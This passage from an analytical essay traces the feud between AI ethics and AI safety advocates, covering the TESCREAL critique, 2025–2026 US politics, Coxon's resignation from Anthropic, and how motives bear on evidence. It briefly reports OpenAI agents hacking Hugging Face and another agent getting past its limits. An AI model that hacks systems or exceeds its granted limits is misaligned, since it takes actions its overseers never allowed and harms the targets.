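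The word "covertly" is hard to defend, since Horizon published its fellows' biographies on its website and Politico used them. But some of Politico's sources had used similar language. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that "it's all kind of hidden". Lazzaro stated a critic's opinion as fact. Politico's editors had also blurred the line between a foundation and an industry by adding the word "industry" to a quotation from Tim Stretton: "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress".

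Politico reported an explanation given by both supporters and critics of the network: Washington had too few staff who understood the technology. All three written versions left this out, and without it the fellows seem to meet only the funder's needs. Horizon's director told Politico that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

The safety side kept its own record of the coverage. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that Open Philanthropy is the main funder of both AI safety and effective altruism. It mildly complains that it was unclear when Bordelon would go back to covering the technology sector's lobbying in general.

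### Three books from 2025

Three books published in April and May 2025 brought these arguments to a wider public. Of the three, *More Everything Forever*, by the astrophysicist turned journalist Adam Becker, puts the most emphasis on intellectual ancestry. Becker writes about race science in rationalist circles and gives at least as much attention to religion. In a Guardian article, *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, he traces the idea of the singularity back through mid-twentieth-century science fiction to apocalyptic Christian movements that hoped to reach heaven through technology. He concludes that the ideas "are no less of a religion than they were a century ago".

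This could fit with the eugenics account, since Galton wanted eugenics to become a kind of religion and Huxley described transhumanism as one. But a hope of living forever resembles many religions, and resemblance alone doesn't show descent. Becker's best arguments don't depend on where the ideas came from. For example, he thinks people won't settle Mars because of its radiation, poisonous dust and thin air.

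Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is mainly a history of OpenAI and contains little about eugenics. Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires that take land, labour and other people's work while claiming to bring progress. She calls the camps inside the industry "boomers" and "doomers" and treats both as believers in something close to a religion. Much of her evidence about harm comes from reporting in places such as Kenya and Chile, so it doesn't depend on claims about the industry's intellectual origins.

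In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna connect the idea of intelligence itself with IQ testing and race science, and they treat a company's claim to be building "general" intelligence as part of that tradition. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* gives them a real example of careless borrowing from it. Showing that the borrowing affects what the machines do is harder, and most objections to the book have concerned its view of the machines.

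The best-known factual objection to any of the three concerned water use, not ancestry. Hao had written that a data centre Google planned in Chile would use more than a thousand times as much water as the population of the surrounding municipality. In late 2025 Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, worked out that the figure was wrong by a factor of thousands. Hao accepted that the units were wrong. Masley was right about the water, though someone who distrusts effective altruists could have predicted that he would attack the book.

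### What scholars do with the paper

Scholars began using the acronym TESCREAL before the paper came out. In December 2023 Neşe Devenot published *TESCREAL hallucinations* in the Journal of Psychedelic Studies, arguing that financial and technology elites promote psychedelic drugs as part of a project that increases inequality. Devenot calls the TESCREAL bundle the "backbone" of their worldview and treats its existence as an established finding. Gina Helfrich drew on the same account in *The harms of terminology*, a March 2024 article against the phrase "frontier AI". In a review of a philosophy book about waste, Yogi Hale Hendlin used the term more as a label for people who over-engineer solutions to problems with human causes.

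After publication, Jaiswal summarised the paper as research for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, while Seth Lazar called the account polemical and Häggström accused Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly. Six works are too few to give proportions, and scholars who find a term useless usually don't mention it. Still, psychedelics, terminology and waste are subjects far removed from the history of eugenics. Dunér's archival work on Huxley comes much closer to testing the genealogy, and supports only part of it.

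The TESCREAL paper gained respectability by appearing in a special issue of First Monday on "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the power and wealth of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast from Tech Policy Press, presented the issue to a policy audience in the same terms. Their claim has some support, since Google tried to make Gebru withdraw *Stochastic Parrots*, but a computer science conference did publish it. First Monday's referees found the TESCREAL argument worth publishing, but that doesn't mean a historian of eugenics had checked every link in it.

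The same issue contained a study that is easier to test, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). Ahmed and colleagues borrow the term "epistemic culture" from sociology, where it means the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They trace the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and how people spread those ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might find the field on a forum, follow its career advice, enter a contest that senior members judge, and cite forecasts from the same circle.

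Some of this also appears in the essay contest that Aaronson meant to enter and in Mukobi's recruiting at Stanford. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is friendlier to AI safety but similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths. However, Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, including the one that studies present harms. AI ethics also has its own conferences, funders and favourite citations, so their study can't show how unusual AI safety is.

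A harsher version of this careful paper appears in the notes to *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, a podcast interview with Ahmed, who also studies China's technology policy. The notes describe a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and say that much of it is rooted in American hostility to China. Fear of China certainly shapes AI policy in Washington, but it can't be a root of Yudkowsky's argument, because he made it when hardly anyone saw China as a rival in AI, and it applies to whoever builds the machine. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the paper more soberly, as a description of a culture, and traces the fear of dominant machines to Wiener's 1960 essay.

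In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should be defined simply as the effort to prevent harm from AI. They find that people in the field tend to define it by future catastrophes or as a branch of safety engineering. They prefer the simple definition because it would put work on bias and privacy alongside work on extinction. Ethics scholars make a similar complaint, but this version doesn't rely on an origin story, so a safety researcher could accept it without accepting claims about eugenics or billionaires.

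### Where the opposite story went

The story that AI ethics is really politics spread mostly through blogs, newsletters and social media. A typical example is *Robots are Racist*, published in Pirate Wires, a newsletter founded by Mike Solana, an executive at Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. The article mocks the lecture that impressed the Middlebury students. Gebru's objections concerned AI's emissions and who would bear them, but the article sums up her position as a belief that money should go only to "Timnit's preferred political projects".

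LessWrong users put more effort into resisting the eugenics story than into telling one about their critics. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres writes that "TESCREALists" may reasonably dislike the name but that it still describes them. A commenter answers that one could say this "about literally any slur". He grants that Torres's description of the ideologies is "copiously sourced", but complains that the most serious accusations have no sources.

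No one on the safety side produced an equivalent of the TESCREAL paper, with an acronym for AI ethics and an account of its intellectual origins. Häggström's essay comes closest. Mainstream newspapers and conservative magazines ran many stories about "woke" chatbots in early 2023, and the topic also reached journals. David Rozado reported in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023) that 14 of 15 political orientation tests placed the chatbot's answers on the left. But he was measuring a company's product, and his results are not evidence of where ethics scholars got their ideas.

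The insularity that Transformer describes probably explains part of the difference. Safety researchers had a forum where they could complain to one another, while many ethics scholars had university posts, journals and practice in talking to reporters. The hostile origin story about AI ethics that reached a large readership was Ochigame's in The Intercept, where he accused the field of serving Silicon Valley.

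## How did politicians and investors take up both stories?

Elon Musk complained about left-wing chatbots before most newspapers did. On 16 December 2022, in a reply to Sam Altman on Twitter, he wrote that "the danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". He probably meant "deadly" literally. He had helped found OpenAI out of fear of superhuman AI, and in August 2022 he had called MacAskill's book on longtermism a close match for his own philosophy. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which he thought would be unlikely to wipe people out because they are an interesting part of the universe.

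Musk shared the safety advocates' fear of extinction but blamed the danger on the kind of caution that people associate with AI ethics. In July 2025 his company xAI tried out his remedy by instructing its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could back them up. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on Musk's social network, and xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction.

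### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen applied the economist Bruce Yandle's account of laws against Sunday alcohol sales to AI regulation. Baptists supported such laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops closed. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government let only a few approved companies sell AI. He thought some Baptists were bootleggers too, writing that "AI safety experts" and "AI ethicists" are "paid to be doomers". He also compared the people who expect AI to cause human extinction to a cult.

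Ethics scholars were making similar points about AI safety that spring. Andreessen shared their view of AI, writing that it is "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". Bender would agree, but would want the public to hold those people to account, while Andreessen wanted governments to let companies build AI as fast as they could.

Marc Andreessen borrowed the safety advocates' complaint about AI ethics. People worried about hate speech and misinformation, he wrote, had taken over the safety advocates' vocabulary, and the original advocates were now trying to rename their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". As a member of Facebook's board, he had watched the arguments over what users could post. He expected AI to go the same way, starting with a few reasonable limits and facing more and more demands until a small coastal elite decided what machines could say.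 In a manifesto in October 2023, he listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as names for one campaign to demoralise society. As an investor in start-ups, he has reason to dislike both camps, since either could bring about rules that his companies would have to obey.

### Both complaints become policy

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he made another venture capitalist, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had been arguing against political correctness since 1995, when he and Peter Thiel published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on multiculturalism at Stanford.

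In March 2025 Wired reported that a federal standards agency had sent new instructions to scientists who worked with America's AI Safety Institute. The agency had deleted terms used by both camps ("AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness") from the skills it expected of the scientists, and it now asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

On 23 July Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to make vendors that break these terms pay for removing their systems. Developers may still build in a political judgement if they disclose it. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts to keep out of models.

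The order's two main examples are an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders, and a chatbot that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first complaint was fair, and Google had apologised for the images in February 2024. But Margaret Mitchell argued in Time that ethics research was not to blame, because Google's developers had not followed ethics researchers' advice to work out in advance how people will use a product.

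That order covers chatbot output. A second order, which Sacks championed that December, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, AI ethics' main subject, on the ground that the law might force models to give false answers. It also threatened California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans.

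Sacks made both complaints about Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he also said it was trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with most of the administration's AI plans. He also cited a study for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that had found Claude less politically biased than most rivals. The capture charge does not fit SB 53 well, because the law, which Anthropic had supported, spares start-ups by placing its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York Times reported that November that Sacks himself still held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest.

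### "Defective altruism"

In early 2026 the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic brought effective altruism into the argument. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel the company's $200 million contract, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth dismissed effective altruism as "defective altruism", according to Futrelle's article in The Nation, *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026).

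Dossier, a conservative newsletter, made the longer case in *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*. It argued that effective altruists think their calculations entitle them to overrule elected governments. It also pointed out that Anthropic had just loosened its own safety policy to stay competitive and had accepted investment from Qatar. Those are reasonable doubts about the company's consistency, but its two refusals had little to do with extinction or the far future. Surveillance is one of AI ethics' central concerns, and Meredith Whittaker had organised Google's staff against military drone work years earlier. The administration was blaming effective altruism for a position that AI ethics advocates had held first.

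### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a British mathematician, announced that he had quit Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030, and that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

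More than 100 million people saw the post. Four days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the government and the leading companies to limit the speed of AI development together. Altman and Musk endorsed it within hours, and chip stocks fell sharply when markets opened the following Monday.

Trump answered the same day, telling Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "the robots will not be taking over" and calling the whole thing a hoax, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). On social media he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of its research, told Fox News that the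 push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks blamed what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The administration was less hostile to the companies. On 29 September Trump and six of them, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. But attacks on effective altruism continued. In a memo, the White House accused it of putting "shrimp over families", the New York Post called it a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller wrote of an "AI Doomsday Cartel".

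The campaign may not have persuaded many people. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. Coxon's warning and the Hugging Face hack could explain the increase just as well.

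### The search for a plot

Right-wing commentators on X soon asked whether Coxon's resignation was a staged campaign. The writer Kevin Bass began tracing the money behind nonprofits such as METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face hack. The software engineer who posts as DataRepublican, known for tools that trace grants to charities, then mapped effective altruism's network. In an essay the night before she released the map, she argued that effective altruists fund AI safety in a circle, have conflicts of interest, and would stop AI by "any means necessary".

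The fullest case for a plot is *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper that Thiel co-founded in 1987. It begins with the Hugging Face hack and goes on to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. The investigation lists the careers, marriages, donors and forum accounts of people connected with the letter, the METR report and Coxon.

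Public records support much of what these critics say about money. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the investigation of the hack. Open Philanthropy's grant list includes $990,000 to help the Centre for Effective Altruism become independent of its parent charity. METR is a less clear case than Redwood. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, which had taken money from donors close to effective altruism, but in 2024 it announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of donors that TED brings together.

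The Stanford Review also makes mistakes. It says that Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute. He is one of several founders and sits on the board, but Max Tegmark is its president. The article links two organisers of the employees' letter, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to effective altruism through their past jobs and donations, but leaves out that both had worked at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation of why they would help AI employees write a letter.

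Its best evidence is the timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his announcement. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people shared the post within 15 minutes, including Daniel Kokotajlo and a lawyer for Encode, an advocacy group that Tallinn's fund supports. Coxon had clearly planned the announcement and had help with it.

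Coxon's account allows for that. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he had decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people spread his message. The disagreement is about whether anyone else was behind his decision, which a grant record can't settle. The Stanford Review includes no reply from him or anyone else it names.

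Ben Goertzel, the AGI developer whom Gebru had made central to her eugenics argument, also suspected a plot. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he described Coxon as a long-time "doomer" who had gone into the industry and chosen his moment to speak, but conceded that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Coxon had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and mixed with rationalists in London. But his later career would be strange for an infiltrator. He spent about three years helping to make models more capable, a friend tried and failed to talk him out of it, and a former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher".

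He had no apparent financial motive either. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still owned OpenAI shares, which would presumably lose value if the government slowed the industry.

Some of the AI industry's supporters thought the plot was meant to win global regulation that favoured the biggest companies. If so, it began badly for them. Chip stocks fell, and a senior Anthropic scientist admitted that the company had no plan. Anthropic recovered and opened its stock market listing that November at around $1.5 trillion, though it might have done so without Coxon.

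The Stanford Review also claims that effective altruists "manipulated a standalone cybersecurity incident". But OpenAI's agents did hack Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused some of its training before Coxon spoke, and another OpenAI agent got past its limits later in September.

### Shrimp and the far future

DataRepublican also wrote in her essay that Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, gives 32 shrimp or 3 chickens the same "moral weight" as one human. Her numbers are close to what the group published in 2023. It estimated a shrimp's "welfare range" at about 0.031 of a human's and a chicken's at about 0.332, and dividing 1 by those figures gives about 32 and 3.

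A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst experiences an animal can have at a given moment. Comparing whole lives would also require counting how long each animal lives, and a farmed shrimp lives for months. So the estimate doesn't mean that killing 32 shrimp is as bad as killing a person. DataRepublican acknowledged that the researchers deny ranking the absolute worth of species, then concluded that effective altruists "do not necessarily consider themselves to be humanity's advocates". The White House memo repeated the shrimp comparison but left out that qualification.

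She also cited an argument that each year without securing humanity's future forfeits 10¹⁴ potential lives. The argument appears to come from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, where he gives that figure for each second of delay in settling space. He argued that avoiding extinction matters far more than avoiding delay.

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, defended the movement by pointing to its help for people alive now. He wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that its supporters had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health had received much more money than AI for many years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

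Robinson may be right about the movement's whole history, but he is wrong about its largest funder's recent grants. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) counted about $840 million in grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. Coefficient Giving's large pledge to GiveWell's charities should narrow the gap from 2026.

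By late November, the search for effective altruist money had extended to journalism. After a scandal in which Jensen Huang lost his job at Nvidia for eleven days, Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026) repeated Bass's finding that two of Huang's prominent critics had a common funder. The newsletter Transformer had called for Huang to resign, and an NPR podcast had devoted five of its first eleven episodes to the scandal. Both had received money from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose main funder is Moskovitz's philanthropy. Transformer discloses this on its website. The article suggests that the money explains the coverage, but the central spy allegation came from the Wall Street Journal, which later withdrew key parts of it.

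### The same donors, a different villain

Ethics scholars had already said much of this. They had named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Open Philanthropy years earlier, and had also called the movement a cult that captures regulators. DataRepublican compares effective altruists to earlier ideologies that demanded sacrifice for a better future, which is close to Torres's explanation for leaving longtermism.

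Dossier even makes the eugenics charge, but bases it on Singer's views, whereas Gebru and Torres begin with Galton and Huxley. Singer has argued that newborn babies don't have the same claim to life as self-aware people, and Dossier says that judging human value by cognition "skates very closely along eugenics lines". Dossier also reports that the podcaster Liron Shapira registered as a Republican to make the issue bipartisan, and treats this as deception. Shapira had publicly announced the registration and his reason for it, so he doesn't seem to have deceived anyone.

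The two stories differ on what effective altruists want. Gebru and Torres place them with Musk, Thiel and Andreessen in the race to build AGI, and argue that the effective altruists' warnings help the companies. Sacks and DataRepublican say effective altruists are trying to stop the race, which would hand power to China or to a world government. The ethics scholars' version is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky, who wants to ban AGI. The right's version is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI and with the effective altruists who helped to staff and fund Anthropic, because a movement determined to stop AI by any means necessary would not have done those things.

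Some conservatives no longer distinguished between the two camps. Futrelle quotes a May 2026 Breitbart column accusing effective altruists of using scare tactics to control AI in the name of "safety and fairness".

### The left replies

Left-wing writers mostly rejected Trump's attack without defending its target. Futrelle called the right's story a conspiracy theory, but the subtitle of his article calls the movement's excesses "far worse" than gloom about AI. The New Republic described effective altruism as a "moral permission structure" that lets rich people see their wealth as a step towards a better world, but acknowledged that the more humble effective altruists often fund worthy projects.

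The magazine's example of a "deranged, eugenic, and laughable" idea is a plan to buy the island of Nauru and build a shelter where effective altruists could survive a catastrophe. It attributes the plan to Bankman-Fried, but according to FTX's lawyers, his brother and an officer of the FTX Foundation wrote the memo proposing it. The memo also proposed a laboratory and "sensible regulation around human genetic enhancement". The attribution is therefore doubtful, but the memo is better evidence for the word "eugenic" than the magazine's own description of the plan.

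Effective altruists look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Jacobin argued that AI safety is not neglected, because investors value Anthropic at over a trillion dollars, and not tractable, because nobody knows how to solve it. The argument about Anthropic confuses money for building AI with money for making it safe. Jacobin's stronger argument is that safety research often makes AI more capable. RLHF, which Christiano and his colleagues developed because they worried about controlling AI, helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

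The writer at Talking Points Memo was the most careful. He found the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism "absurd and nonsensical", and said it gave him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI believe in them. But he warned against concluding from this that "AI is fine".

Maréchal brought the TESCREAL account to policymakers on the same day that Gold described the government's campaign. She wrote that colleagues in advocacy groups disliked the acronym and that she was happy to use other words. Her title refers to a "cult of AI", and her main example is Musk. She argued that "the kooks are now in power". In her view, the administration's allies belonged to the same cult as the people the administration was attacking.

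### Did a common opponent bring the camps closer?

Ethics and safety advocates sometimes cooperated on legislation. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which would have blocked both laws meant to prevent discrimination and laws meant to prevent catastrophe. Civil-rights groups and safety organisations such as Encode opposed the proposal, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Each side had its own reasons to object, so neither had to change its opinion of the other.

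Their statements from the autumn of 2026 were no friendlier. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) treated the attention as a victory. Under the heading "Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList", it cited a New York Times profile that traced Amodei's ideas to Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, and it announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute". Bender and Hanna had criticised Bernie Sanders that year merely for hosting a panel on existential risk.

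Singer answered the Trump administration by defending effective altruism's charities, and Robinson said it was false to equate the movement with AI safety. Amodei, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, says he is not part of the movement. None of the three asked ethics scholars for help in these replies. Safety campaigners had also found allies on the right, such as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Ethics scholars had little reason to welcome these alliances.

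Yet the camps had begun to want some of the same things from government. After Democratic gains in the November midterm elections, Torres listed the "out-of-control AI race" among the urgent problems for the new Congress. Safety campaigners would have agreed, but Torres hoped to reach the younger members first, to warn them about the ideologies behind the race.

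## When does an origin or a motive count against a claim?

Coxon's critics spent the autumn of 2026 tracing his friends, his reading and the donors of the nonprofits around him. Even if they had traced all of these connections accurately, they would not have settled whether he was right that AI could kill everyone. Judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. But most people would rightly read a report on the safety of cigarettes differently after learning that a tobacco company had paid for it.

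### Ezekiel Bulver's discovery

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes from this that he doesn't need to refute people's arguments.

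Lewis illustrates the right order with a bank balance. Someone does their accounts and decides that they have plenty of money, and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend would learn nothing about the balance by studying the person's psychology, but could settle the matter by checking the sums. If the sums are wrong, wishful thinking may explain the error. Lewis says the Bulverist tries to show that the other person "has causes and not reasons", as quoted by a reader on *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), a post on the blog A Pilgrim in Narnia.

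Both camps have attributed a claim to a motive without showing that the claim is wrong. Yudkowsky's phrase "academic-left handwringing" attributes research on bias to academic politics without identifying a mistake in it, and Whittaker's "redemption tour" treats Hinton's warnings the same way. Häggström came closer to following Lewis's rule of showing that a view is wrong before explaining why people hold it. He disputed ethics scholars' objections to existential risk before guessing at the psychology behind them, so readers can assess his argument separately from that guess.

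Lewis's rule is easy to follow when anyone can check the claim, as with a sum. But most people can't check whether a language model is hiding something from its developers, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. People have to decide how far to trust those who make such claims, so they have reason to ask about motives.

### Beliefs that would have arisen anyway

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term "genetic fallacy" to a 1934 book by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. In a 1938 book, Hans Reichenbach insisted that how someone arrived at a theory and whether the evidence justifies it are separate questions. He seems to have had a personal reason for this, since the Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. As Srinivasan points out, if Reichenbach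 was right, these circumstances have no bearing on whether his distinction is a good one.

Srinivasan's oldest example is the Greek thinker Xenophanes, who said that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. This suggests that the Greeks would have imagined human-looking gods whatever the gods were like, though it doesn't prove that the gods don't look human. She calls this "alethic indifference", meaning that we have no independent reason to expect the process that produced a belief to produce true ones. A lecturer's belief that she is in a lecture hall is different, because she got it by looking.

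Some philosophers hold that people aren't justified in keeping a belief with such an origin. Srinivasan doubts that anyone can establish this as a general rule. In the version she finds most promising, people know something only if the way they formed the belief could not easily have misled them. She imagines a critic using this condition to dismiss her own feminism as leftist indoctrination, since she would have had different beliefs with a different education. She would answer that she reflected on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, rather than simply believing what she was taught. The critic would object that she is assuming feminism is right. But the critic is assuming it is wrong, and she sees no neutral description of her method that they could agree on.

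The argument also casts doubt on the critic's own beliefs, because they came from an education too. So did the rule about knowledge, which Srinivasan says is more common among people who recently studied philosophy at Oxford.

People in both AI camps must believe they had what Srinivasan calls "genealogical luck", a background that happened to put them in a position to see the truth, whether they learned to look for injustice in software during a sociology doctorate or read Yudkowsky at 15. That belief isn't irrational. People born after Darwin are lucky in this way compared with the theologian William Paley, who saw a designer's work in nature and died before Darwin was born. Srinivasan is confident that Paley would have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence, but she notes that people who disagree about religion or morality can share their evidence and still disagree. The quarrel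 over AI involves both kinds of disagreement. Experiments can show whether a model pursues goals that nobody gave it, but not how to weigh a wrongful arrest against a chance of extinction.

### A motive in numbers

A more practical test, from probability theory, is to ask how often the speaker would make the claim if it were false. The figures in the following example are invented.

A listener thinks there is a one in five chance that a new AI model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. The head of the company that built it then warns that it is. She would say so 90% of the time if the model were dangerous. Warnings also bring her attention and investors, so she would say so 60% of the time if it were safe. To update the odds, the listener multiplies them by the ratio of those two percentages:

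1/4 × 90/60 = 3/8

Odds of 3 to 8 are a probability of about 27%, so the warning has hardly moved the listener. Now suppose that the warning comes from an inspector with nothing to gain, who would give it 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe:

1/4 × 90/10 = 9/4

That is about 69%, so a listener who had mistaken the company head for a disinterested witness should drop to 27% on discovering her motive. That is still above the original 20%. Even a speaker who warned every time, whatever the facts, would leave the probability at 20%. A motive can make someone's word worthless as evidence, but it counts against the claim only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false. People who treat Altman's commercial interests as a reason to think AI harmless are therefore inferring too much.

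The calculation also shows why shared origins matter. If six such company heads each warned independently, the listener would multiply by 1.5 six times and reach odds of nearly 3 to 1, higher than they would reach on the inspector's word. If five of them were repeating the first, the odds would stay at the 3 to 8 reached after one warning. A movement's history can therefore help to show how many separate witnesses it has. More than 350 people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but some had learned the argument from the same few books and forums. Hinton's reasons, which came from his own work on neural networks, add more evidence than another signature from someone who had just read *Superintelligence*.

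In practice nobody knows the percentages. A critic who assumes that Amodei would warn 60% of the time even if AI were safe, and an admirer who assumes 10%, will each find their opinion of him confirmed. Costly conduct such as Kokotajlo's is some independent evidence of a speaker's sincerity, but not of their judgement.

### What sponsors do to drug trials

Medical researchers have measured how studies' findings vary with their funding. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. The review combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by funding source. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

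A risk ratio of 1 in the table would mean that industry-sponsored studies and other studies had the outcome equally often.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
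| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 in every 100 independently funded trials favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in every 100 sponsored trials did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The interval for harms is too wide to show a difference either way. In the last row, conclusions matched the study's own data less often in sponsored studies than in independently funded ones.

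A careful reader of a single trial would probably miss the problem. The usual checks for bias found no faults that could explain the difference, and sponsored trials did better at blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is taking which drug.

Companies might also get better results because they pay to test only promising drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. In one of her examples, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, and in one of the three with other funding. Three trials are very few, but Oostrom found the pattern across her data.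 She concluded that publication bias was an important cause. When unfavorable results go unpublished, the published record can mislead even if every published trial is honest. Oostrom also concluded that registering trials in advance may reduce this bias.

These ratios don't apply directly to AI. The closest parallel to a drug company's trial is an AI company's test of its own model. A foundation that funds research on extinction is more like a charity devoted to one disease. Such a charity has no drug to sell, but its grantees might lose their funding if the disease turned out to be rare.

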